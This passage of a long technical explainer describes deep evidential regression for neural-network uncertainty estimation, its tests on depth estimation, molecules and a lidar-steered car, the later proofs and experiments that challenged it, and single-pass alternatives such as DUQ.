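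The epistemic variance is always the aleatoric variance divided by ν. The variance of an average follows the same formula. If an instrument with a variance of 4 measured the distance to a parked lorry four times, the average of the measurements would have a variance of 1. The output ν therefore acts as a count of *virtual observations* behind the predicted distance, and α plays a similar role for the noise level. With ν = 40, the epistemic variance would fall to 0.1 while the aleatoric variance stayed at 4.

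The network computes the count from its weights, as it does the distance, and the four observations do not correspond to any four training images. The network has seen no overturned lorries, so ν ought to be close to zero for one, but the formulas do not ensure this.

In the MIT depth-estimation network, going from one output per pixel to four added just 119 weights to the existing total of about 7.8 million. The only other change is a function in the last layer that keeps ν and β above zero and α above one.

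### Training for fit and against false evidence

Training compares the four outputs with the true distance, y. Averaging over every mean and variance that the Normal Inverse-Gamma distribution allows gives a *Student-t distribution* for y, centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β(1 + ν) / (να). It looks like a Gaussian with fatter tails, because the variance might be larger than the network's estimate.

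The tails of the distribution can change whether the car brakes. The car at 41 kilometres per hour needed 13 metres to stop. With the four outputs above, the Student-t distribution gives a 0.43% chance that the object is nearer than that, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so the car should brake. A planner that kept only the total variance of 5 and assumed a Gaussian distribution would get 0.09%, just below the threshold, and would drive on.

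The first part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true distance under the Student-t distribution:

½ log(π / ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log((y − γ)² ν + Ω) + log(Γ(α) / Γ(α + ½))

where Ω = 2β(1 + ν) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the example outputs, this comes to 1.56 if the true distance is exactly 20 metres, 2.86 if it is 23 and 5.17 if it is 26.

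A network that minimized only this part would be overconfident, so the second part penalizes evidence in proportion to the error:

|y − γ| × (2ν + α)

The total loss is the first part plus λ times the second part, the penalty, and the engineer chooses the weight λ. If the prediction is exactly right, the penalty is zero no matter how much evidence the network returned. If the true distance is 23 metres, the penalty for the example outputs is 3 × 11 = 33. With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.33 to the first part, for a total loss of 3.19.

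Now suppose the network had returned ν = 40 virtual observations instead of 4 and left the other outputs unchanged. The first part of the loss, which measures the fit to the data, would rise only from 2.86 to 2.99, but the penalty would rise from 0.33 to 2.49. The penalty therefore does the most to keep ν low. Meinert and colleagues later proved that the fit to the data cannot separate the two uncertainties at all.

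This makes the choice of λ important. On a simple test problem, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training data shrank to nothing as the researchers lowered λ, and grew too large when they raised it. The right value also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres would make every error and the penalty 100 times larger, but would change the first part of the loss only by a constant. The researchers used 0.01 for the simple problem and 0.1 for depth estimation.

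A reviewer of the paper raised a more basic objection, that errors can come from noise as well as from ignorance. If a thousand images of pedestrians at dusk all produce large errors, the penalty lowers the evidence for such images and so raises the epistemic uncertainty, even though the network has seen plenty of them. Amini and colleagues responded with an extra experiment on artificial data that were noisiest in the middle of the training range. They divided each error by its expected size before applying the penalty, so that an error of 4 metres counted for less where such errors were normal. With this change, the method separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. However, the experiments in the main part of the paper used the plain error, so the objection still applies to them.

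### From a curve to indoor rooms

The simple problem was the curve y = x³, on which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had tested their ensembles. The training points lay between −4 and 4, and the test range extended from −6 to 6. With the penalty switched on, the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty was small within the training range and grew outside it. The researchers could tell that λ = 0.01 was "a good choice for this problem" because they knew the true curve outside the training range. An engineer who had only road images could not check the network's uncertainty on other kinds of images. Testing different values of λ on some unfamiliar images would help, but the method would then depend on such images for tuning, even if not for training.

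The next test used nine of the small regression problems on which earlier papers had tested dropout and ensembles. Amini and colleagues took the accuracy and likelihood scores for those two methods from the earlier papers. The evidential network had the lowest average negative log-likelihood on seven of the nine problems. It was about level with the ensemble on building energy efficiency (1.39 against 1.38) and narrowly last on power-plant output (2.81 against 2.79 and 2.80). Amini and colleagues call it the top performer on all nine, which is true only if differences within the margin of error count as ties. Dropout had the smallest typical error on six of the nine.

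The evidential network was also faster, taking about one millisecond per prediction, while each competing method took between 2.9 and 3.8 milliseconds even with its five runs in parallel.

Depth estimation was a harder test, in which the network had to estimate the distance of every pixel in an indoor photograph. It trained on more than 27,000 pairs of photographs and measured depths, and no room appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives averages over three training runs for each kind of model.

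| | Evidential network | Ensemble of five | Dropout, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.8 million | 39.2 million | 7.8 million |
| Time per image | 3 ms | 10 ms | 31 ms |
| Typical error (inverse depth) | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −1.13 | −1.08 | −1.23 |

The ensemble was about as accurate as the evidential network, and dropout had the best likelihood, but the scores varied too much for these differences to mean much. The errors are measured in inverse depth, which gives less weight to distant objects. A drop of 0.02 in inverse depth changes an estimate of 2 metres to 2.08, but one of 8 metres to 9.5. Such errors may be acceptable indoors, but a car has to judge distances of 40 or 50 metres.

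The evidential network was the best calibrated. Amini and colleagues measured calibration error with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues and found 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. As they removed pixels, starting with the most uncertain, the error on the rest fell steadily. The gap between the evidential network and the ensemble is modest, though, and recalibrating the ensemble on held-out images might have closed it.

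The importance of the speed difference depends on the size of the images. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 6 centimetres while the evidential network processes one of these photographs and 20 centimetres while the ensemble does, a difference too small to matter for braking. But the photographs measured only 160 by 128 pixels, and a two-megapixel camera image has about 100 times as many. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the car would travel about 6 metres with the evidential network and 20 metres with the ensemble. A car's computer may also be weaker than a laboratory's graphics card.

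### Unfamiliar scenes and altered images

To test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers showed the indoor network outdoor driving scenes. The AUROC for telling these from indoor rooms was 0.99 for the evidential network, 1.0 for ensembles and 0.99 for dropout. The paper fairly describes its result as on par with the other methods. But the test was too easy to show which method is best, because streets differ from rooms in nearly everything a network could measure. Testing a network trained on ordinary traffic on images of overturned lorries, or one trained on summer roads on images of snow, would have been more relevant to self-driving cars.

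The result is still useful, because the evidential network matched the others with one run and without having seen any outdoor scenes in training, but it covers only one pair of datasets. In their reply to the reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that their method "provides no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They argued from their experiments, and from similar results with related methods, that uncertainty usually rises there. They also expected training on some unfamiliar images to improve the method, but considered requiring such images too restrictive for most uses.

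In the last experiment, a program calculated which direction of change in each pixel of an indoor photograph would increase the network's error, then shifted the pixel slightly in that direction. A person can barely see the difference. As the researchers increased the size of the shift, the errors of all three methods grew, and so did the evidential network's uncertainty. The uncertainty was highest in the parts of the image where the errors were largest.

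These alterations targeted only the predicted depth. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty output could presumably look for changes that raise the error while keeping ν high, which the experiment does not test. The paper states that its purpose was not to propose a defence.

### The press release and the paper

MIT announced the method in November 2020, a month before the team presented it at a conference. MIT News' *A neural network learns when it should not be trusted* suggested that the advance might save lives. It described a car at a junction that could decide "it's probably clear, so stop just in case" instead of driving on. The paper did not test such decisions. Its networks estimated depths in recorded photographs, and no planner used the estimates.

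The announcement correctly says that the network consistently marked the outdoor scenes as uncertain, but it omits that dropout and ensembles did so equally well. It also goes beyond the evidence from the altered photographs when it suggests that the method could help detect falsified data in "the age of deepfakes". Those photographs showed real scenes with small changes meant to mislead a network, whereas a deepfake is a realistic forgery meant to deceive people. A depth network might have no trouble with a forged picture of an ordinary kitchen, in which case its uncertainty should stay low.

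"Deep Evidential Regression" is more cautious than the publicity and names two main limitations, the need to tune λ and the difficulty of removing the right evidence when correcting the uncertainty. It also calls for tests of other distributions for the variance, since the Inverse-Gamma was chosen for mathematical convenience and may affect the estimates.

Amini and colleagues also warn that as uncertainty estimates improve, people "will inevitably become increasingly trusting" of a network's predictions and of its ability to catch dangerous decisions before anyone carries them out. They therefore recommend redundancy, so that an independent part of the system can catch a mistake. The inattention behind the crashes in Williston and Tempe supports the warning. A driver who expects an alarm whenever the car is unsure has even less reason to watch the road, so an alarm that works 99 times in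 100 could leave the driver less prepared for the one it misses than having no alarm would.

### A car that discounts its own failed sensor

The MIT group then tested evidential outputs on a real car. In *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (2021), Liu, Amini and colleagues fitted a Toyota Prius with a lidar that scans ten times a second, and trained a network to steer from the scans and a rough map. The training data came from only 29 kilometres of suburban driving, so the researchers also rotated the scans by up to 10 degrees and corrected the steering to match, which taught the network to return to its lane.

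At each moment the network predicts how sharply to steer now and at several points further along the road. By the time the car reaches a given point, it has several predictions for it, made from different places. The car averages them, weighting each by one divided by its epistemic variance. Suppose two earlier predictions are to steer 2 degrees left, each with a variance of 1, and the newest, made just as the lidar fails, is to steer 10 degrees right with a variance of 100. A plain average would steer the car 2 degrees right, but the weighted average would steer it 1.9 degrees left, close to the two earlier predictions.

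Training differed from the original method in two ways. First, a separate output with its own heavily weighted loss learned the steering, and the evidential outputs supplied only the uncertainty. Second, the penalty used 2α + ν instead of 2ν + α. This matches the usual statistical interpretation of the distribution, in which the mean is estimated from ν observations and the variance from 2α. For the example outputs the two totals are 10 and 11, so the change matters little, but it would matter more if ν and α were very different.

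On the test track, Liu and colleagues made the lidar fail every 50 metres. With plain averaging, each failure affected the steering at several points, because the bad predictions stayed in the average. With evidential weights, the car held its lane much better and the safety driver had to intervene less often. Both versions averaged predictions over the same stretch of road and differed only in the weights, so this is fairly direct evidence that the uncertainty estimates were useful. The evidence is limited, however, because the team ran each trial only twice.

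Without sensor failures, the weights made little difference. The researchers also started the car at an angle to the road and counted how often it returned to a stable position within ten seconds. It succeeded 89% of the time with either evidential weights or plain averaging, and 85% and 86% of the time with the networks that used only their newest prediction.

A failed lidar is also easy to handle in one respect, because the car still has good predictions from a moment earlier. The car divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so only their relative sizes matter. It steers the same way whether every prediction has a variance of 1 or 100. In a kilometre of fog, all the predictions could become uncertain together, and the weighting alone would neither slow the car nor alert the driver. The group had not yet tested such conditions. MIT CSAIL's *More efficient lidar sensing for self-driving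 cars* lists bad weather and interaction with other vehicles as next steps.

### Molecules and a company

The method also spread to chemistry, where networks predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made or measured. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024), a review of the field, Soleimany and colleagues were among those who applied deep evidential regression there. Their 2021 study concerned candidate drugs. An imperfect uncertainty estimate is more acceptable in this work than in driving. A chemist who sees a promising prediction with high uncertainty can measure that molecule next, and the result will improve the network. If the uncertainty was misleading, the chemist only wastes some laboratory work. Chemists also don't have to decide within a fraction of a second, so an ensemble would often do as well if enough computing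 power were available.

Rus has said that using the tool for drug discovery made the group realise how powerful it could be. Later in 2021 she founded a company, Themis AI, with Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi. Its software product, Capsa, wraps around a customer's existing model and adds uncertainty estimates to the outputs. In a talk for MIT Startup Exchange, the company presented a free, open-source version that also looks for bias and for wrong labels in the training data.

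By June 2025, Themis AI had worked with telecommunications companies on network planning and with oil and gas companies on interpreting seismic images, according to MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know*. Many of its customers were building large language models and wanted a confidence estimate for each answer. The article does not mention deep evidential regression. That method predicts quantities and does not carry over directly to text, so a tool meant for any kind of model probably needs several techniques. The company's growth is therefore weak evidence about how widely engineers use the 2020 method.

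The company's claims are also stronger than the paper's. In the 2025 article, Rus speaks of offering "guarantees that the model is working correctly", and Amini says that Themis AI lets any AI predict its own failures. Five years earlier, they had told reviewers that their method offered no guarantee on unfamiliar inputs. Capsa may well do better than the original method, but the article gives no measurements to show it.

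One of the company's plans is a form of deferral. Stewart Jamieson, its head of technology, described small models that do most of the work on phones and other devices and forward a task to a central server when they are unsure. That would suit a car less well than a phone, because a car in a tunnel might not receive the server's answer.

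## Proofs and tests that challenged evidential networks, 2021 to 2026

Within a year of MIT's announcement, Meinert and Lavin (2021) showed in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that the mathematics of deep evidential regression is flawed because the data do not determine how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Later papers found related problems in evidential networks for classification. These objections concern what the uncertainty estimates mean and whether they are useful despite these problems, not the predictions themselves.

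### One fit, many splits

MIT's model treats a measured distance as the result of two random draws, first of a mean and then of the noise around it. The training data contain only one measured distance for each image, which reflects both draws. From many such measurements, a network can learn how widely the true distances scatter around its predictions, but not how much of the scatter came from each draw.

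Meinert and colleagues traced the problem to the formulas. The fit to the data depends on a Student-t curve, which has three parameters (its centre, its scale and the fatness of its tails), but the network has four outputs. Two of them, ν and β, affect the curve only through its squared scale, β(1 + ν) / (να), so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The first row below uses the example outputs from the previous section, with α = 3, and the other rows give exactly the same curve.

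| ν | β | Squared scale | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty for an error of 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3.33 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.33 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

The part of the loss that measures the fit is the same in all three rows, whatever the true distance, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Only the penalty differs. It equals the error times 2ν + α, so training pushes the network towards the last row, and towards a still smaller ν. With ν = 0.01 and β = 0.099, the curve does not change, the penalty is 3.02, and the epistemic variance is 4.95 out of a total of 5. In theory the loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero, where all the network's reported uncertainty is epistemic, however many images it was trained on. Meinert and Lavin note that the calculation becomes unstable near that point, so in practice training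 does not reach it.

The total variance is 5 in every row, so the data do determine the total. A car that brakes according to the Student-t curve gets the same 0.43% chance of a nearer object from all three rows. The split matters when the right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. Slowing down for a clearer view would be reasonable in the first row, while handing over the decision and saving the images for training would be reasonable in the last.

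### Speed of learning as a hidden signal

Meinert and colleagues wanted to know why MIT's epistemic estimates rose on unfamiliar inputs if the loss can't determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They repeated the experiment with the curve y = x³. They drew 1,000 training points, added noise with a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, and trained 50 networks from different starting weights. As in the MIT paper, the epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range. But the aleatoric estimate, which should have been 3 throughout, peaked at only about 0.7.

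The scale of the Student-t curve was close to 3, so the networks had learned the size of the noise but attributed it to the wrong source. Within the training range, α settled near 2, which implies a total variance of about 18. A standard deviation of 0.7 accounts for only 3% of that variance.

They argue that ν reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. Where the network learns slowly, errors stay large for longer and ν falls further. Once the fit is good, ν hardly changes, so its final value depends largely on errors in the first few passes through the data.

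Slow learning can have causes other than scarce data. In this experiment, the data points were spread evenly over the training range, so differences in learning speed within that range must have come from something else, such as the steepness of the curve.

The signal also depends on how the optimization happens to proceed. When the researchers added a similar penalty to simpler losses, training drove ν to zero almost immediately, even with a very small penalty weight, and ν carried no information. In the MIT loss, ν, α and β jointly set the scale of the curve. The optimizer has to get that scale right before it can reduce ν further, so ν takes longer to reach zero. In effect, the method works because training stops well short of the loss's minimum. Meinert and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic and say that only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful.

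### Attempts to correct the split

Meinert and colleagues proposed using the scale of the Student-t curve as the aleatoric uncertainty instead, and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. In the table above, the scale is 1.83 metres in every row, so the data determine the new aleatoric measure. The new epistemic measure is 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the row, so it is as arbitrary as the old one.

They also divided each error by the scale before applying the penalty, much as Amini and colleagues had done in their reply to a reviewer. They tested this on a flat line with one narrow pulse and noise ten times larger on one side of the pulse than on the other. With the original loss, the epistemic estimate included some of the noise, which made it lopsided. A corrected loss, which also replaced the Student-t curve with a Gaussian, made the estimate symmetric. On the cubic curve, however, the corrected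 loss gave results that varied much more between training runs.

Meinert and Lavin had earlier suggested a different repair, which fixes the ratio between α and ν by setting 2α = rν, and drops the penalty. This removes the ambiguity, but the engineer has to choose r. With α = 3, a ratio of 1.5 gives the first row of the table, 6 gives the second and 24 gives the third. They accept that their method can no longer determine the overall size of either uncertainty. Changes in the estimate from one image to another then depend on α, which describes the tails of the curve and is hard to learn from small samples. In a test with 100 networks and 300 data points, the estimated uncertainty usually rose where the points were sparse, but not in every network.

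The most awkward result for the MIT method came from the depth-estimation task. Using the MIT group's own code, Meinert and colleagues found that the method's epistemic estimate was almost the same as the scale of the Student-t curve, which normally measures noise. Their own measure, 1/√ν, was less useful for finding errors. They then trained a plain mean-variance network, the 1994 design with no epistemic output. After 45,000 training steps, its predicted standard deviation was less well calibrated than after 26,000, but better at separating indoor rooms from unfamiliar scenes.

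Evidential outputs may therefore not have been necessary for MIT's result on outdoor scenes. The researchers suspect that the network predicts too large a spread wherever it fits badly, but they call this speculation. The effect is also unreliable, since the aleatoric variance of Kendall and Gal's depth network did not rise on indoor rooms.

### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Epistemic uncertainty on inputs like the training data should shrink as examples accumulate and eventually vanish. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) used repeated tosses of one coin to examine whether evidential classifiers behave this way in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*.

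Without a penalty, the usual losses are lowest when the output puts all its weight on a single probability. After three tosses with two heads, the best output is infinite evidence that the chance of heads is 67%, the same certainty as after three million tosses. A penalty pulls the output towards the flat distribution, but it applies to every training example and so grows with the data, whereas a Bayesian prior enters the calculation only once and has less influence as data accumulates.

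Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly where this leads. The first two authors were at MIT, though not in the group that developed deep evidential regression. They proved that several apparently different evidential classifiers all train towards the same fixed target:

α(k) = 1 + p(k) / λ

Here p(k) is the true probability of class k and λ is the weight of the penalty, which the engineer chooses. The target does not depend on the number of training examples, and 1/λ acts as the sample size instead. With λ = 0.1, the target for a fair coin is 6 for heads and 6 for tails, which is what Bayesian updating from a flat prior would give after five heads and five tails. The standard deviation of the probability of heads is then 14 percentage points. After 10,000 tosses, Bayesian updating would reduce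 it to 0.5 points, but the evidential target would still give 14.

The aleatoric estimate also depends on λ. For a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the average entropy under the target distribution is 0.94 bits with λ = 0.1 and 0.80 bits with λ = 1.

The theorem describes an ideal network with unlimited data, so Shen and colleagues also trained real networks on growing numbers of photographs. Accuracy on test images rose, but the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The simple formula for the target applies to losses based on the log-likelihood. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, but there is no simple formula for it. The analysis of this loss assumes that the penalty acts on all the evidence instead of only the evidence for wrong classes.

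This result supports the objection better than the 2022 paper did. Shen and colleagues found that two of that paper's three proofs treated the entropy of a point mass as zero, when for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. With this error corrected, the theorem about small penalties no longer holds. Their own theorem replaces the one about large penalties and covers every λ above zero.

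The simulation in the 2022 paper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not show the uncertainty levelling off as data increases. With λ = 1, the entropy of the output for a fair coin fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. Bengs and colleagues took the remaining uncertainty as support for their theory, but the entropy was still falling by about 1.6 bits for every tenfold increase in data, close to the 1.7 bits expected from ordinary Bayesian updating.

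### Why the loss cannot reward honesty

For ordinary probabilities, proper scoring rules such as the negative log-likelihood give the best expected score to an honest forecast. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for an equivalent that would reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty honestly. They concluded that no useful one seems to exist, so a better loss may not solve the problem.

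The coin and the Swahili word from earlier sections show why. The correct outputs are 100 and 100 for the coin and 1 and 1 for the word, but both pairs give each outcome a probability of 50%. With a loss that compares the output with the outcome, any given output therefore has the same expected loss in both cases. If 100 and 100 minimizes the expected loss for the coin, it also does so for the word, so the loss can't make the correct output the only best one in both cases.

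The theorems in the 2023 paper are broader because, under certain conditions on the loss, they also exclude scoring rules for which an honest report only ties for best. A loss that scores only the average probability seems to be an exception, since honest reports tie for best under it. But it gives the same score to every spread with the same average, so it would not help an engineer measure epistemic uncertainty.

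The paper also covers regression and applies its result to the MIT loss, which can penalise a network for justified certainty. Suppose a network has learned the average distance of a parked lorry exactly, but measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres leaves an average error of about 1.6 metres. With λ = 0.1, each virtual observation in ν adds 0.1 × 1.6 × 2 = 0.32 to the average loss. If ν correctly reflected 1,000 observations, it would add 320, far more than the slight improvement in fit could offset.

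Shen and colleagues point out that these results apply only when the loss compares a distribution with single outcomes. If engineers can construct a sensible target distribution by other means, they can train a network to match it directly.

### A comparison with repeated training

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for judging whether an evidential network's uncertainty is right. Suppose many fresh training sets of the same size were collected and an ordinary network was trained on each. The spread of the networks' predictions for a given input would show how much the answer depends on which data happened to be collected. Under the proposed standard, an evidential network should report roughly this spread after training once.

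The researchers used an artificial two-class problem because collecting hundreds of fresh datasets of road images is impractical. The probability of one class varied smoothly between 50% and 90% over the training range. They drew 100 datasets to obtain the reference spread, then trained evidential networks on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

The results depended on when the loss averages over the possible distributions. The MIT loss averages the predicted probabilities and then scores the result, while most evidential classifiers score each possible prediction and then average the scores. Without a penalty, networks trained by averaging scores were almost completely certain, even with 100 examples. A penalty widened their uncertainty bands, but the bands were still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Networks trained by averaging probabilities first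 reported more uncertainty, but the amount could change greatly between training runs on the same data. Adding a penalty made the runs more consistent. None of the six values of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5, removed the mismatch.

The accompanying theorems explain part of this. One is that, without a penalty, many different evidential outputs fit equally well, both for distances and for classes. Another is that a penalty pulling the output towards a fixed distribution sets a total budget of epistemic uncertainty for the training examples. The network can vary how the budget is divided among them, but λ determines its size. If λ is small enough, the budget is too small to match the reference.

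That last theorem is fairly weak. It proves only that some values of λ fail, so a well-chosen one might still come close, and the MIT penalty is of a different type. The reference spread is also only one possible standard. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the network's design and training. Like an ensemble, it would miss an error that all the networks share.

The table shows which results apply to the MIT method and which only to other evidential networks.

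| Finding | Classification | Regression | MIT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fit does not determine the epistemic uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training aims at a fixed target, whatever the amount of data | Yes | Some methods | No |
| No useful loss rewards honest reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A penalty can prevent a match with the reference spread | Yes | Yes | No |

The 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues covers only classification. Shen and colleagues extend their fixed target to some regression methods but say that it does not include the MIT loss, for which they rely on the argument of Meinert and colleagues.

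### Evidential networks as detectors

The proofs do not explain why evidential classifiers get good results on unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues argue that the networks act as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, with the total evidence as the detection score.

Other researchers had already built energy-based detectors on this principle. They trained an ordinary classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated class scores is large for familiar images and small for unfamiliar ones. Training an evidential classifier does nearly the same to the sum of its parameters. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the target sum is 10,010 for a familiar image. If the training set also includes unfamiliar images, their target sum is 10.

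This would explain why, in their tests on CIFAR-10, detection generally improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. An effective sample size of 10,000 for every image makes little sense as a statement about knowledge, but in a detector it widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also replaced the evidential loss with a squared error that pushed the outputs towards the same targets, and detection was about as good. The theory behind the original loss therefore seems to contribute little to the result.

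However, when the training set contains no unfamiliar images, the loss does not require the sum to be small for them. On artificial data with two input values, one network trained this way could not separate the familiar region from the rest. Similar networks did better on photographs, where training on unfamiliar images brought no clear advantage. The benefit depended partly on the network's design. One method that trained on unfamiliar images worked better after the researchers removed batch normalization.

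Past tests show that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs well, but the theory does not establish this. An overturned lorry, for example, shares many features with upright ones, so the network may still produce a large sum of evidence for it.

### When a ranking is enough

Some critics defend a limited use of these networks. Meinert and colleagues argue that the exact uncertainty value matters less if the system uses high uncertainty only to reject a prediction and fall back on a person. For that purpose, they consider a heuristic that needs no unfamiliar images for training "still highly valuable". Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative uncertainty, which probably explains why evidential networks do well at it.

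For example, an engineer could set an alarm to sound for the most uncertain 1% of familiar images. It would sound for the same images whether the network's variances were correct or all 100 times too large. The criticism also largely doesn't apply to MIT's lidar experiment, because the car used only the relative sizes of its variances to weight its steering predictions. The ratios between the variances had to be sensible as well as their order, and the car's improvement on the test track suggests that they were.

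The defence has limits. Retraining can change the scale of the uncertainty estimates, so the engineer has to reset the threshold each time. Noise in the data can also raise the epistemic estimate and make the ranking wrong. If grainy pedestrians at dusk rank above overturned lorries, a carmaker that labels its most "unfamiliar" images first will spend its budget on more pictures of dusk. Some decisions also need a probability rather than a ranking, such as whether to stop because the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. The car could use the Student-t curve for this, since the data do determine its scale, but only on roads like those in the training set.

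### Repairs to evidential learning

The fix that best answers the objections avoids training on single outcomes. Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a different random 80% of the training images. They then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the 100 sets of probabilities, a technique called *distillation*. The network's epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. It performed best or close to best in tests of detection and selective prediction, and its lead was clearest on CIFAR-100.

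Training 100 networks takes a lot of computation, but the carmaker can do it before delivery, and the car runs only one network. The uncertainty estimates still need careful interpretation because subsets that each contain 80% of the same data overlap heavily. The variance of a simple average across these subsets is only about a quarter of its variance across fresh datasets. The final network also learns to imitate the others on the training images, so it may not reproduce their disagreement about something absent from those images, such as an overturned lorry.

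Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) addressed a different weakness in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. On CIFAR-100, one standard evidential classifier reached only about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary softmax network. They attribute this to the requirement that evidence can't be negative. If a network's raw outputs for an image are −2, −1 and −3, a ReLU turns them all into zero evidence. Changing −1 to −0.9 still gives zero, so the loss does not change and the network learns nothing from that image. Other common functions make the learning signal very small instead of zero. The images affected are often the difficult ones that the network most needs to learn from.

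Pandey and colleagues propose adding a loss term that encourages evidence for the correct class, which can restart learning. They describe their work as separate from the debate about whether evidential uncertainty is reliable. The extra term does not specify how many observations the network's evidence should represent, so the objections of Bengs and Shen remain.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, gave evidential classifiers a Bayesian interpretation in which each label updates a prior as if it were several observations. The number of observations depends on the penalty weight. The framework combines several earlier variants and makes their hidden choices explicit, including the strength of the prior, W. The uncertainty is W divided by the sum of W and the total evidence. For ten classes and 40 units of evidence, the standard choice of W = 10 gives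 an uncertainty of 0.2, as in the earlier example. With the same evidence, W = 2, which some researchers recommend, gives about 0.05.

The order of the images stays the same, but the example shows how much the numbers depend on a setting. Liu and Gao accept that the uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data, and they classify what remains as *distributional uncertainty*. This is separate from uncertainty about the network's weights, which these networks leave out. Their classification describes the output more accurately, but an engineer still cannot tell from it whether more data would help.

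Both recent repairs concern classification, and neither resolves the ambiguity between ν and β in the MIT method, which Meinert and colleagues said they could not fundamentally fix.

### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

MIT had suggested in its announcement that the network's uncertainty could help detect falsified data, but the supporting experiment altered images only to change the predicted depth. The program that finds pixel changes that move γ away from the true distance can also find changes that raise ν, and it can do both at once.

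In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kopetzki and colleagues tested this kind of weakness by attacking evidential classifiers, including some inspired by Sensoy's and Malinin's work. Small, deliberate changes to the inputs made the uncertainty estimates unreliable for separating right answers from wrong ones, recognising altered images, and telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that the problem extends beyond evidential networks, with an attack that also worked on deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It left a classifier's answers unchanged but could make it more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

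These experiments tested classification, so they do not measure how easily someone could fool MIT's depth network, but they weaken the case for using its uncertainty to detect tampering.

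## Other estimates from a single run, 2020 to 2026

Training does not ensure that an evidential network will return little evidence when shown an unfamiliar object, such as an overturned lorry. A more direct approach is to measure how far a new image lies from the training images. From 2020, several groups did this by comparing *features*, the few hundred numbers that a network computes from an image just before its last layer. Comparing pixels works badly because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel.

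### Why a strange image can have familiar features

Features contain only what the network needed for its training task. Suppose a network has learned to tell lorries from cars by their length. An overturned lorry is as long as an upright one, so both get the same features, and the distance between them is zero. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named this effect *feature collapse*. It can improve accuracy, because a classifier often does better by ignoring irrelevant details, but the training data don't show which ignored details would matter in a new situation. For example, a classifier that needed neither in training will ignore both an abnormal medical measurement, which should probably raise an alarm, and the temperature on a distant planet, which should not.

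The usual remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs x and x′ with features h(x) and h(x′), it requires

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two images at a distance of 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit prevents collapse. The upper limit stops tiny changes in the pixels from causing large changes in the features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) adds that this smoothness helps the network generalize.

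### DUQ: distance to class centres

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, *deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), replaces softmax with a centre for each class. The score for class c is

K(c) = exp(−d(c)² / (2σ²))

where d(c)² is the average squared difference between the centre and the image's features, after a class-specific matrix has transformed them. With σ = 0.1, an image at a distance of 0.05 from a centre scores 0.88, and one at a distance of 0.3 scores 0.01. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is the network's confidence. If the image is far from every centre, all the scores are close to zero, so the network can signal "none of these", which softmax cannot.

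Training raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others, while each centre follows a running average of its class's features. To prevent collapse, the loss includes a penalty of λ × (g² − 1)², where g is the slope of the summed scores as the pixels change. The penalty is zero at a slope of 1 and grows as the slope gets flatter or steeper. In a small test, a version that penalized only steep slopes left the network confident on inputs far from the training data. The researchers call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because a slope in one direction doesn't stop the network from ignoring changes in other directions.

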